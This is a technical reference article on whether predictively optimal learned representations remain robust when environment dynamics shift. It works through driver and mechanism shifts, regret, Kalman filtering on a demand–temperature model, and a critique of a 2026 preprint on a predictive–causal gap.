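# Whether predictively optimal representations stay robust when environment dynamics shift

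## What a predictive representation is and what can change beneath it

A predictive representation is an internal summary of past observations that a machine-learning model computes to forecast what comes next. Training adjusts the summary to minimize forecast error on recorded data. The data come from an environment, whose dynamics are the rule that determines its next state from its current one. If the dynamics change, the summary that worked best on the old data may keep working, need only a small repair, or fail completely. It is an open question how much the outcome depends on whether the summary reflects causes or only correlations.

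Electricity forecasting shows how a relation that a model has learned can change. Producers have to schedule generation ahead of demand, so they use models fitted to historical consumption to forecast demand from the calendar and the weather. When France locked down in spring 2020, weekday demand stopped following its usual pattern. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the usual models performed poorly from the start of the pandemic. The relation they had learned between demand, weather and calendar had changed. The three researchers reduced the errors by letting the models adjust as new data arrived and by using what Italy's earlier lockdown had shown.

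### What "predictively optimal" leaves open

An encoder turns past observations into the representation, also called the latent, and a predictor computes a forecast from the latent. Prediction error is the gap between forecast and outcome, often measured as a squared difference. The risk R(f, P) of a model f is its average prediction error over a data distribution P.

A model is "predictively optimal" when it has the lowest attainable risk for a given forecasting target, set of models, and data.

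Which representation counts as predictively optimal can depend entirely on the prediction target. *Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) defines a demanding goal called predictive sufficiency, which requires the distribution of all future observations given the latent to equal their distribution given the entire past. Latent transition error is a different objective, defined as the squared distance between the latent the predictor forecasts and the latent the encoder computes one step later. An encoder that maps every observation to the same constant achieves zero transition error, but its latent is useless for forecasting anything else.

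The model class and the training distribution matter just as much. Suppose the target y equals x² exactly, and the model class contains only straight lines. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the training data, the optimal line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of about 0.006. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the optimal line is y = 1/3, even though the relationship between x and y is the same. When the first line is used for values of x spread evenly between −1 and 0, its error rises to about 1.34. If the model class included parabolas, the optimal model would be y = x² for either training distribution, and it would have no error on the new values.

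The latent itself can also be constrained. Quellec lists several such constraints, including minimality, which penalises information about the past that the latent carries beyond what prediction needs. If the latent is limited to a single number but two quantities affect the future, the optimal latent is the compromise between them that gives the lowest average error on the training data. If one of the quantities later varies more widely, a different compromise would be best. So "predictively optimal" means having the lowest expected error attainable for a stated target, model class, training distribution and set of constraints on the latent. Being optimal in this sense guarantees nothing about performance under any other distribution.

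### Causal models and interventions

To describe what can change, it helps to have a model of how the data arise. Picture a country that heats its homes with electricity. Outdoor temperature influences electricity demand, and it also influences how many scarves the shops sell. Scarf sales have no effect on demand. As a graph:

scarf sales ← temperature → electricity demand

Demand is the target here, the variable to forecast. Temperature is a driver, a variable that causally influences the target. Scarf sales are a nuisance feature, a variable that correlates with the target but has no effect on it.

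A causal model consists of such a graph plus a mechanism for each variable, the rule that produces it from its direct causes. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write each mechanism as an assignment, X := f(parents of X, U), where U is random noise independent of the noise in the other assignments. The joint distribution of temperature T, demand D and scarf sales S is then a product with one factor per mechanism, P(T) · P(D | T) · P(S | T).

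An intervention overwrites one or more of these assignments and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, and a soft one changes its function or its noise. Interventions are what distinguish a causal model from a statistical one. An observer can rightly expect high electricity demand on a day of heavy scarf sales, but if the government hands out a million scarves in July, demand does not change. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe reasonably well, although a change in the stork population would not affect births. They add that observations of the two variables alone cannot determine the causal graph, because the same data could arise if storks bring babies, if babies attract storks, or if economic development drives both.

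The argument for expecting mechanisms to change one at a time starts from the idea that they are separate parts of the world, so altering one does not alter the others. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The spread of altitudes differs between the countries, but the physics that makes high places cold should be nearly the same in both. If the data are factored into altitude and temperature given altitude, the second factor carries over between countries, whereas if they are factored into temperature and altitude given temperature, neither factor is guaranteed to carry over. Schölkopf and colleagues draw from this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal factors.

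In the scarf country, a change of fashion alters only P(S | T) in the causal factorisation. If the same data were modelled as P(S) · P(D | S) · P(T | S, D), all three terms would in general have to be re-estimated. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) gives this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal modelling, since a modular model needs only partial adaptation after a shift. However, the idea that a shift leaves some mechanisms unchanged is a hypothesis about the world, and it covers only small changes. A large change such as a national lockdown can alter several mechanisms at once, by closing the scarf shops and changing household electricity use in the same week.

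### What can shift

A driver shift changes how the driver behaves but leaves the target's mechanism unchanged. In an unusually mild winter, for example, the temperature distribution P(T) changes, but households respond to a given temperature as before. A model that captures this response correctly at every temperature remains accurate. The straight line fitted to x² failed under this kind of shift because it approximated the mechanism well only over the range of the training data.

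A mechanism shift changes the rule that produces the target. If households replace electric radiators with wood stoves, P(D | T) changes because a cold day no longer raises electricity demand as much. A forecaster who knows the old causes still needs either new data or another variable that accounts for the change.

In a nuisance shift, an observed feature that does not influence the target starts to behave differently, as when scarves become fashionable all year round. A forecaster who uses only temperature is unaffected, but one who relied on scarf sales now makes errors. If the thermometer was unreliable, however, the predictively optimal model before the shift did use scarf sales, because they supplied information the thermometer missed.

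Whether a change counts as a mechanism shift or a driver shift depends on which variables the graph contains. In a graph of weather, calendar and demand, the French lockdown was a mechanism shift. If the graph also includes where people spend the day, much of the lockdown becomes a driver shift, and demand may have responded to occupied homes and empty offices much as it always had.

### Three things "robust" can mean

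Researchers use "robust" for properties that can come apart. The plainest is that the error stays the same after the change. A more forgiving standard asks that the error stay close to the best attainable after the change, and the shortfall has a name, regret:

Regret(f, Q) = R(f, Q) − the lowest risk any model in the class attains on Q

where Q is the distribution after the shift. Finally, one can ask how quickly the model recovers once it gets new data.

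The gap between error and regret comes mostly from noise. Suppose the variance of random fluctuations in demand rises from 1 in training to 4 afterwards, because rooftop solar panels now make demand on the grid depend on passing clouds that nobody can forecast. Even a perfect forecaster's mean squared error rises from 1 to 4, but its regret stays at zero, so the higher error doesn't show that the forecaster is fragile. Regret can also rise while error stays the same, which is easier to miss. If the noise variance falls from 4 to 1 and a model's error stays at 4, its regret rises from zero to 3.

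*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows how this can lead a learner to choose the wrong model. One data source always produces 0.1. Another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. The learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its prediction for both sources.

| Guess | Squared error, constant source | Squared error, coin | Worst error | Worst regret |
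|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst error selects 0.6. This is a bad guess for the constant source, and it reduces an error that is almost entirely coin-flip noise by only 0.03. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) makes the same point about regression on several data sources, where the noisiest source can dominate the worst-case squared error and regret corrects for each source's noise level.

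Regret isn't always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang also construct a case with two distributions in which minimizing regret selects a model with errors of 0.5 and 0.9, although most people would prefer the alternative, which has errors of just over 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. Regret also depends on the model class, so a bad model can have low regret if every model in the class is bad.

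In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) argue that a model with the correct causal structure adapts faster when a change affects only one or a few mechanisms, since most of what it learned still holds. They propose using speed of adaptation as a training signal for finding that structure. The advantage depends on the change being sparse. Fast recovery by itself is also weak evidence of causal structure, since the adaptive models of Obst and colleagues improved during the lockdown by tracking new consumption data.

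### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo asked how autonomous an economic relation is, meaning how wide a range of changes in the rest of the economy it would survive. He gave the example of measuring a car's top speed at each position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road. The resulting relation is accurate enough for holding any given speed, but it can fail as soon as some working part of the car changes. The laws of friction are highly autonomous because they describe one part of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others. Schölkopf and colleagues count Haavelmo's work as an early statement of the idea that mechanisms change independently.

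Haavelmo also explained why the data seldom reveal this problem in advance. A factor can have a large potential influence on the target but no factual influence in a particular sample, because it hardly varied there. For electricity demand, one such factor is whether people are allowed to leave the house. Before 2020, a forecaster could omit it with almost no loss of accuracy.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas applied this kind of argument to the large forecasting models of the day. He accepted that they forecast well over short horizons but denied that this was evidence about what would happen under a new policy. The models' equations describe people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, which in turn depend on the policy. One example is the Phillips curve, the historical link between higher inflation and lower unemployment. In Lucas's version, firms produce more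 when prices rise faster than they expected. As long as average inflation holds steady, expected inflation is constant, and an econometrician finds a stable trade-off in which more inflation brings more output. If a new policy permanently raises average inflation, firms expect higher inflation once they know the policy, and the extra output disappears.

The resulting errors can be large. Lucas gave the example of an investment tax credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. Firms that know this pattern rush to invest while the credit lasts. On his figures, when the credit arrives, the increase in the capital they want to hold is about 4.5 times what a model that treats every credit as permanent would predict.

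This complicates the division between driver and mechanism shifts, because the government changes only how a driver behaves, and the fitted mechanism changes as a result. A deeper relation, such as how firms respond to a price surprise, may still hold. Haavelmo had already remarked that autonomy is relative in this way. On robustness as recovery, Lucas noticed that forecasters kept their models accurate by adjusting the intercepts after each run of errors. This worked well for the next few quarters but gave no reason to trust the models' long-run simulations.

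### Why equal training error does not settle the matter

Training well and keeping the model with the lowest error on held-out data doesn't reliably prevent these failures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish two reasons in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Sometimes the optimal model has to use a feature that will later stop being predictive. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so ignoring it would have raised the training error. In other cases, many models reach nearly the same error but only some are sound, and the training procedure picks one arbitrarily. They call such a procedure underspecified.

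D'Amour and colleagues' clearest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For illustration, β = 1.1 with D = 1 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 a day, but infections peak at about 0.4% of the population in the first case and about 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that models fitted to the same early data could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart, depending on where the optimisation started. The forecasts differ even though the dynamics stay the same, because the epidemic reaches a stage that the training data did not cover.

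A similar pattern appears in real data. The same team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different variants to represent clusters of closely correlated ones. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank. Their performance varied far more on participants outside that group, and the rank correlation between their performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

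Any reversible recoding of a predictively sufficient latent is also sufficient, and Quellec notes that different training runs can produce equally valid latents with fundamentally different structures. Two such latents may hold the same information about the training distribution, yet a limited predictor may extrapolate from them very differently.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains sets of models to have similar error on the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. It cautions that in an underspecified problem, a model can do well after a shift by accident, so one success doesn't guarantee success after the next shift. Narrowing the choice of model requires information that the training loss lacks. Epidemiologists use data on how long patients carry the virus, which constrains D, and on how often people meet, which constrains β. Invariant prediction methods look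 for such information by comparing several data sources.

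## Two coupled variables and the changes each predictor survives

A system of two variables is small enough to solve by hand, and it still has room for both a driver shift and a mechanism shift. Let s be electricity demand and e the outdoor temperature, both as deviations from their usual levels, so that each averages zero. From one time step to the next they follow

s(t+1) = 0.05 s(t) + c e(t) + noise of variance 0.05

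e(t+1) = a e(t) + noise of variance 0.10

with c = −0.90 and a = 0.98. Demand is the target and temperature the driver. The negative c means that warm weather lowers demand, as in a country with electric heating. The number a is the driver's persistence. At 0.98 a warm spell loses 2% of its strength per step and takes about 34 steps to fade by half. The parameters come from a preprint, Liu's *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026). The weather story and the calculations in this section are this reference's own, and they agree with the preprint's figures where the two overlap.

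### Solving for the best predictors

After running for a long time the system becomes stationary, which means that its variances stop changing from step to step. That gives one equation for each unknown. Write Vₑ for the variance of e, Vₛ for the variance of s, and C for their covariance:

Vₑ = a²Vₑ + 0.10, so Vₑ = 0.10 / (1 − a²) = 2.525

C = 0.05aC + caVₑ, so C = caVₑ / (1 − 0.05a) = −2.342

Vₛ = 0.0025Vₛ + c²Vₑ + 0.10cC + 0.05, so Vₛ = 2.312

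The best prediction from both variables is 0.05 s − 0.90 e, which is the target's mechanism without the noise. Its mean squared error is 0.050, all of which comes from the noise.

When a predictor uses only one variable, its best coefficient is the covariance between that variable and the next value of s, divided by the variable's variance. For e alone, the coefficient is −0.946, slightly larger in magnitude than the true −0.90 because it also captures the effect of the omitted 0.05s term. The error increases very little and still rounds to 0.050.

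For s alone the coefficient is

b = 0.05 + cC / Vₛ = 0.05 + 0.912 = 0.962

and the error is Vₛ(1 − b²) = 0.174. Demand has almost no direct effect on its own next value (0.05), yet the best predictor multiplies it by nearly one. The other 0.912 comes from using demand as a thermometer. High demand now suggests that the last step was cold, cold weather persists, and so the next demand figure will probably be high too. Putting the formula for C into b shows what this inference relies on:

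b = 0.05 + c²aVₑ / [(1 − 0.05a)Vₛ]

The s-only coefficient depends on the weather's persistence a, both directly and through the two variances. The slope of Lucas's Phillips curve depends on monetary policy in much the same way.

### The weather becomes changeable

Next, a drops to 0.30 while everything else, including the fitted predictors, stays the same. A warm spell now keeps only 9% of its strength after two steps. Households respond to temperature exactly as before, so this is a pure driver shift.

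The variance of temperature drops to 0.110 and that of demand to 0.142. Refitting the s-only predictor on the new data would give a coefficient of 0.241 and an error of 0.134. The frozen predictor still multiplies by 0.962. Its regret is the squared gap between the two coefficients times the new variance of s:

(0.962 − 0.241)² × 0.142 = 0.074

That raises the error from 0.174 to 0.208. The predictor used to account for 92% of the variation in demand, but it now does worse than always forecasting zero, which would give an error of 0.142.

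By the same formula, the error depends strongly on the direction of the shift. Suppose the forecaster had trained in changeable weather, with the coefficient 0.241, and the weather then became persistent. The gap between the coefficients is the same, but the variance of s is now 16 times larger, so the error is 1.375, compared with an attainable 0.174.

Of the other two predictors, the one that uses both variables keeps its error of 0.050, and the error of the one that uses e alone rises by about 0.0001. Their coefficients describe how demand responds to temperature, and that response has not changed. In Haavelmo's terms, −0.90, unlike 0.962, is autonomous with respect to the weather's persistence.

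This protection covers only the next step. Forecasting demand two steps ahead requires predicting the next temperature, even when both variables are observed, and the best prediction is a e(t). With a kept at 0.98, the two-step error rises from 0.131 to 0.172 after the shift, although 0.131 is still attainable. Observing the same two causes can therefore be enough for a robust one-step forecast but not for a two-step forecast, which also uses the driver's mechanism.

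### Households change their response

In an extreme mechanism shift, a returns to 0.98 and c switches from negative to +0.90. Households have replaced their radiators and bought air conditioners, so warm weather now raises demand.

The predictor on both variables still subtracts 0.90 e where it should add it. It is wrong by 1.80 e at every step, and its error becomes

1.80² × 2.525 + 0.05 = 8.23

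That is more than three times the error of always forecasting zero. The predictor that uses only e has an even higher error, 9.10, because its coefficient was slightly further from the new true value.

The s-only predictor's error remains 0.174 after the flip. The formula for b contains c only as a square, so the best coefficient stays at 0.962. Demand still persists because temperature persists, whether temperature raises or lowers it.

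| Predictor | Training conditions | Driver shift, frozen | Driver shift, refitted | Mechanism shift, frozen | Mechanism shift, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s alone | 0.174 | 0.208 | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.174 |
| e alone | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 9.10 | 0.050 |
| s and e | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 8.23 | 0.050 |
| always zero | 2.312 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 2.312 | 2.312 |

A sign flip suits the s-only predictor perfectly, but the ranking also reverses, by a much smaller margin, if c only weakens from −0.90 to −0.45. The s-only error then falls to 0.112, just above the lowest attainable error of 0.110, while the error of the predictor that uses both variables rises from 0.050 to 0.561.

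Predicting a target from its causes therefore protects the forecast against changes elsewhere in the system, but not against a change in the mechanism that the forecast uses. A predictor that relies heavily on that mechanism can lose the most accuracy when it changes. Whether the correlational or the causal predictor is more robust depends on which parameter changes.

This analysis assumes that a and c can change separately, which the equations don't guarantee. Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that a system can be causal without being modular in this way. For example, if households buy air conditioners because heat waves have started to last longer, a change in a brings a change in c, and a forecaster who prepared for a driver shift faces both changes.

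### When nobody can see the driver

If the thermometer breaks, the forecaster has only the record of past demand. The s-only predictor used just the latest value, but the forecaster should be able to estimate the temperature better from several. The best way to combine them is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960).

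The Kalman filter is built on a rule for merging two imperfect estimates of the same quantity. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (Pei, Fussell and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two devices that measure the temperature of a processor core. Even the less accurate device's reading contains information. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. With variances v₁ and v₂, the merged estimate has variance v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂), which is smaller than either.

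In the demand system, the first estimate of e(t) is a prediction carried over from earlier data. The second comes from the newest demand figure. Since s(t+1) − 0.05 s(t) equals c e(t) plus noise, dividing it by c gives a reading of the temperature with an error variance of 0.05 / 0.81 = 0.062. The filter then alternates between two steps:

1. Update: average the prediction and the reading, with weights inversely proportional to their variances.
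2. Predict: multiply the result by a to get a prediction for the next time step. The variance of this prediction is a² times the variance of the average, plus 0.10 for the new noise in the weather.

After a few rounds the variances settle down. If P is the variance of the prediction, it has to satisfy

P = a² × 0.062P / (P + 0.062) + 0.10

which gives P = 0.141. The reading then gets a weight of g = P / (P + 0.062) = 0.70, and the prediction gets the remaining 0.30. To forecast demand, the filter adds 0.05 times the latest demand to c times the predicted temperature. The error is 0.81 × 0.141 + 0.05 = 0.164, a modest improvement on the 0.174 available from the latest value alone.

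The Kalman filter achieves the lowest mean squared prediction error possible from past observations when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the forecaster knows the system's parameters (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2020, *Online Learning of the Kalman Filter with Logarithmic Regret*). Pei and colleagues note that it remains the best linear method without the Gaussian assumption.

One of the parameters it needs is a. To see where a ends up, write y(t) for s(t+1) − 0.05 s(t), the part of the next demand figure that current demand does not directly produce. Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues (2018), in *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems*, unroll the filter's recursion into a weighted sum of past observations. Doing the same here gives

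forecast of y(t) = 0.682 y(t−1) + 0.203 y(t−2) + 0.061 y(t−3) + …

The first weight is ag. Each later weight is the previous one times a(1 − g), which is 0.298. Adding these two numbers makes g drop out:

ag + a(1 − g) = a

So anyone who has the optimal predictor can calculate the persistence of a variable that the forecaster never saw: 0.682 + 0.298 = 0.980. Two different values of a therefore can't share an optimal predictor, and a predictor that is optimal in persistent weather must be suboptimal in changeable weather.

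The same holds for any optimal predictor, whatever its design. Under squared error, the best forecast is the average outcome given the history, and a given system has only one such average. A neural network that reached an error of 0.164 on this data would therefore have to compute the same function as the filter. The best one-step predictor did not depend on a when the temperature was visible, but it does when the temperature is hidden. In the language of representations, the filter's running estimate of the temperature is the latent, and the encoder that computes it from past demand has the hidden dynamics built into its weights. More training, or more data from the same weather, would only fit a more precisely.

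When a drops to 0.30 but the filter still uses 0.98, its error rises to 0.179, compared with 0.134 for a filter with the right a. Its regret of 0.045 is smaller than the s-only predictor's 0.074, so the longer history helps somewhat, but forecasting demand as 0.05 s(t) and ignoring the temperature altogether would give an error of only 0.139. *Quantification of mismatch error in randomly switching linear state-space models* (2020) derives the general form of this effect. The filter's estimation error behaves as if it received an extra input, proportional to the gap between the true and assumed dynamics times the true hidden state. A wrong a therefore adds little error while the temperature stays near its usual level and much more when it moves far from it.

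Flipping the sign of c does not affect the forecasts, whose error stays at 0.164, because a history of demand looks the same whether c is −0.90 or +0.90. But the filter's estimate of the temperature now has the wrong sign. Its computed variance is 0.141, while the true mean squared error is about 9.68. Tsiamis and Pappas note that many different descriptions of a hidden state generate the same observations. So good forecasts of demand are no evidence that the latent tracks the temperature correctly, and anyone who used the latent to decide whether to issue a heat warning would get the decision backwards.

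The filter's own variance cannot serve as an alarm either, because, as Kozdoba and colleagues point out, the filter computes it without using the observations. In *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies*, Kurt and Orguner (2025) likewise find that when a filter's assumed dynamics differ from the true dynamics, its reported covariance no longer reflects its actual errors.

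### What re-estimation could recover

A forecaster can tell from the forecast errors, without a temperature reading, that the frozen filter's assumed persistence is too high. When a Kalman filter has the right parameters, its successive errors are uncorrelated. After the driver shift, the frozen filter's successive errors have a correlation of about −0.24, because its forecasts carry too much of each deviation forward, overshoot, and are then pulled the other way.

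Re-estimating a from the new data would eventually reduce the error from 0.179 to 0.134. Most of that gain doesn't require a new encoder, because the old representation is still usable here. If the forecaster keeps the old latent and only multiplies its contribution to the forecast by 0.25, the error falls to 0.1340, compared with 0.1338 for the fully correct filter.

The s-only predictor also needs just one new coefficient. Refitting it on n new observations leaves a regret of roughly 0.134/n, so 20 steps would cut the regret from 0.074 to about 0.007. But this works only if the forecaster discards the old data. A pooled regression weights each observation in proportion to the variance of s, which is 16 times as large in the old data. After 1,000 steps of persistent weather, it would take about 16,000 steps of changeable weather to move the pooled coefficient halfway to its new value.

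This makes the theoretical guarantees for adaptive forecasting less useful after a shift. Tsiamis and Pappas regress each observation directly on a window of earlier ones instead of estimating a and c. They prove that the total excess error over the ideal Kalman filter grows only polylogarithmically with the number of observations. But they assume that the system never changes, and they fit the regression to all past observations. Kozdoba and colleagues assume only that the data are bounded, but they compare their method with the best single filter for the whole sequence. If a changes halfway through, that filter is a compromise between the two regimes. Fitting only to recent data allows faster adaptation but gives noisier coefficients when nothing has changed.

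If the temperature is visible and c flips, recovery can be very quick. At a typical temperature deviation of about 1.6, the first forecast after the flip misses by about 2.9, compared with usual noise of around 0.22. A single observation at that deviation determines c to within about 0.14. But when the temperature is near its usual level, the data contain almost no information about c, and the old coefficient still forecasts well until the next heat wave.

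If the temperature is hidden, demand data cannot reveal the sign of c. The forecaster can recover its size only by knowing how noisy the weather is, because a strong response to small temperature swings produces the same demand as a weak response to large ones. Forecasting demand requires only the combined strength of the response and the weather noise. The forecaster can also recover the persistence a from demand data, and a flexible model trained on many values of a could learn to infer the current one from recent history. The re-estimation would then happen inside the representation.

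## The 2026 claim of a gap between prediction and causal structure

The parameters of the demand and temperature system come from Kejun Liu's May 2026 preprint, which draws a much broader conclusion from them. Liu argues that a model trained to predict tends to represent a system's surroundings instead of the system itself, and that this is a structural limit of learning that making models larger doesn't remove. If that were right, a predictively optimal latent would be fragile almost by construction.

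Liu calls s the "system" and e the "environment", but e is a variable that acts on s, so it is called the driver here. Liu's standard for a causal representation is the encoder that outputs s and ignores e, labeled NZ for Nakajima-Zwanzig, a formalism from the physics of open systems. *Operator-Valued Hardy Spaces and Kramers-Kronig Relations for Non-Markovian Quantum Memory Kernels* (Liu, 2026) uses the same formalism in quantum physics.

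### Liu's argument and experiments

The encoder compresses the two variables into one number,

y = w₁ s + w₂ e, with w₁² + w₂² = 1

The condition on the weights is called unit norm. A predictor forecasts y(t+1) as α y(t), with the best possible α, and the risk is the mean squared error of that forecast. Because the target is the latent's own next value, not the next demand figure, this is latent self-prediction. Its error is the transition error that Quellec distinguishes from predictive sufficiency.

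With the parameters of the previous section, the system-only encoder has an error of 0.174 and the driver-only encoder 0.100. A mixture whose weights point 43.7 degrees away from the system axis has the lowest error, 0.074. This example proves the formal version of Liu's Theorem 1, which says that for some stable linear systems, the best encoder is not the system-only one. Liu also shows that the result still holds under small changes to the parameters. A corollary adds that allowing a richer class of encoders cannot make the system-only encoder optimal, since a richer class can only lower the minimum error further.

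In the abstract, Liu goes well beyond the theorem by stating that every optimal encoder encodes the driver when the driver is slower or less noisy than the system.

Three sets of experiments back this up. In the largest, Liu trained small neural encoders on 539 versions of the two-variable system with five random seeds each, 2,695 runs in all. Each encoder φ received a "causal fidelity" score,

|∂φ/∂s| / (|∂φ/∂s| + |∂φ/∂e|)

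which is 1 if the latent responds only to s and 0 if it responds only to e. The mean was 0.49, and 2.5% of runs scored above 0.70. The networks' prediction error averaged 0.7% of the best linear encoder's.

Liu then gave the system 10, 50 or 100 drivers instead of one and searched numerically for the best linear encoder. The encoder's fidelity was around 10⁻⁸, which Liu calls causally blind. With 100 drivers, its error was 92% lower than that of the system-only encoder.

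The last experiment used a Duffing oscillator, a spring that stiffens as it stretches, driven by a slowly drifting force. Liu trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a small kind of recurrent neural network, to forecast the next step from a window of past values of both the oscillator and the force. Some networks had to forecast both variables, while others had to forecast only the oscillator, a restriction of the loss that Liu calls "operational grounding". Liu counted a network as "environment-dominant" if one of its hidden units correlated more strongly with the force than any did with the oscillator. By this measure, 55% of the unrestricted networks and 24% of the grounded ones were environment-dominant. When Liu made the force decay three times as fast and doubled its noise, the median error of the unrestricted networks rose by a factor of 1.82, while that of the grounded networks stayed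 the same (1.00).

There appears to be no published reply or replication as of October 2026. The checks below are original to this report and were computed from the preprint's equations and settings.

### The optimum is a latent that barely varies

The optimal encoder gives the system slightly more weight than the driver (0.72 on s and 0.69 on e), although it is supposed to track the driver instead of the system. Its angle from the system axis is 43.7 degrees, which is less than halfway to the driver axis.

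Demand is roughly −0.90 times the previous temperature, so the latent, 0.72 s + 0.69 e, is roughly today's temperature minus yesterday's, each multiplied by a bit less than 0.7. This subtraction cancels the persistent part of the weather and leaves almost nothing but the newest random noise, which cannot be forecast. The latent's correlation with its own next value is 0.044, and no linear encoder of this system can get below 0.043, so Liu's predictive optimum is almost the least predictable latent available.

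It wins because the risk depends on scale. Write ρ for the correlation between the latent and its own next value. Then

R = Var(y) × (1 − ρ²)

An encoder can lower this error by making the latent more predictable or by making it vary less. The unit-norm constraint prevents the encoder from shrinking all its weights together, but the weights can still point in a direction in which s and e cancel out. Here, this cancellation reduces the latent's variance from above 2.3 to 0.074, and the forecast removes only 0.2% of the remaining variance.

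| Latent | Variance | Correlation with its next value | Error | Error as a share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s alone | 2.312 | 0.962 | 0.174 | 7.5% |
| e alone | 2.525 | 0.980 | 0.100 | 4.0% |
| 0.72 s + 0.69 e (Liu's optimum) | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 99.8% |
| 0.88 e − 0.48 s | 4.441 | 0.987 | 0.117 | 2.6% |

Liu nearly noticed this. When a penalty on the latent's variance failed to move the encoder back towards s, Liu noted that the direction of least variance also lies at 43.7 degrees, and concluded that prediction and compression favour the same non-causal answer. But they do so because the objective already minimises variance.

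Unit norm also makes the result depend on the units of measurement. Converting the temperature deviations from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the optimal weights to about 0.89 on demand and 0.46 on temperature, and raises Liu's fidelity score for the optimum from 0.51 to 0.66.

The uncoupled case is the clearest counterexample to the abstract. If temperature has no effect on demand (c = 0), the driver is still far more persistent than the system, at 0.98 against 0.05. Yet by Liu's own calculation the system-only encoder has the lower error, at 0.052 against 0.100, because the variable it encodes, though almost pure noise, varies little.

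The supplement is also inconsistent about weak coupling. Liu reports in one passage that the system-only encoder is suboptimal at any nonzero coupling, and in another that it stays optimal up to about 0.42. The first claim is correct at a coupling of 0.3, where the system-only encoder has an error of 0.095 and an encoder 17 degrees off the system axis has an error of 0.055. This does not depend on the sign of c, because counting warm deviations as negative instead of positive flips that sign without changing the physics. But the best encoder for positive c may need weights of opposite sign, which a search over angles from 0 to 90 degrees would miss.

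Researchers who work on self-prediction have guarded for years against this kind of shortcut, whose extreme form is a constant latent. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) lists remedies: a layer that standardises the latent, a loss that pushes the latents of different states apart, or a requirement to reconstruct the observation. *SJEPA* (2026) adds that a preference for simple latent dynamics strengthens the incentive to take the shortcut, because the easiest way to simplify the dynamics is to remove all variation from the latent.

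### What remains when the variance is fixed

The obvious fix is to hold the latent's variance at 1. The error is then 1 − ρ², which depends only on the latent's predictability, not its units.

In the last row of the table, the best latent is 0.88 e − 0.48 s, which gives temperature nearly twice the weight of demand and has a correlation of 0.987 with its own next value. Its score on Liu's fidelity measure is 0.35, below the 0.51 of the unit-norm optimum. So part of the thesis holds, in that an encoder that has to make its own latent predictable does lean towards a slow driver, and in this example the correction strengthens that result.

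Slow feature analysis does the same thing by design. It finds the combination of signals that changes least from one step to the next, subject to unit variance. For a latent with unit variance the mean squared change is 2 − 2ρ, so in the demand system slow feature analysis would give the same combination. That combination is even more persistent than the weather (0.987 against 0.980), because demand depends partly on yesterday's temperature and a two-day average fluctuates less than a single day's value. The main finding of *How slow is slow?* (2009) is that the method detects signals slower than the force driving the data. *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process* (2026) aims to recover the slow driver, a hidden parameter that drifts over time, by applying slow feature analysis to statistical summaries of a time series.

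The objective favors the more persistent variable, regardless of its place in the causal graph. It favors the driver, temperature, because of its persistence and not because it is outside the system. Swapping the two persistences, so that demand has 0.98 and temperature 0.05, leaves temperature as the cause of demand. But with everything else unchanged and both variables measured in standard deviations, demand's share of the weight in the best unit-variance latent rises from 34% to 93%.

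Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, found the reverse case in trained networks, where an outside variable can vanish from a predictive latent instead of dominating it. The study used small synthetic images in which a patch showed one of two values. The patch evolved independently of the agent's actions but determined which action earned a reward. When its value was a fresh coin flip at each step, an encoder trained to predict its own future latents dropped it, and a linear classifier could read the value off the latent only 51% of the time. In a second set of images, where Pendharkar varied how often the value repeated, the classifier's accuracy was 61% for a coin flip and 100% for a value that never changed. The patch was equally important to the agent throughout.

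Liu's example also depends on compressing two variables into one number. A latent with two numbers could hold both. The corollary about capacity enlarges the set of functions the encoder can compute but keeps the latent one-dimensional, so it doesn't address this.

### The driver is a cause of the system

Liu treats attention to e as a failure to represent causes, even though e is a cause of s. A latent that computes demand's mechanism exactly, 0.05 s − 0.90 e, has a causal fidelity of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, which is nearly the lowest possible score. The system-only encoder, which uses demand as a proxy for temperature, has a perfect score.

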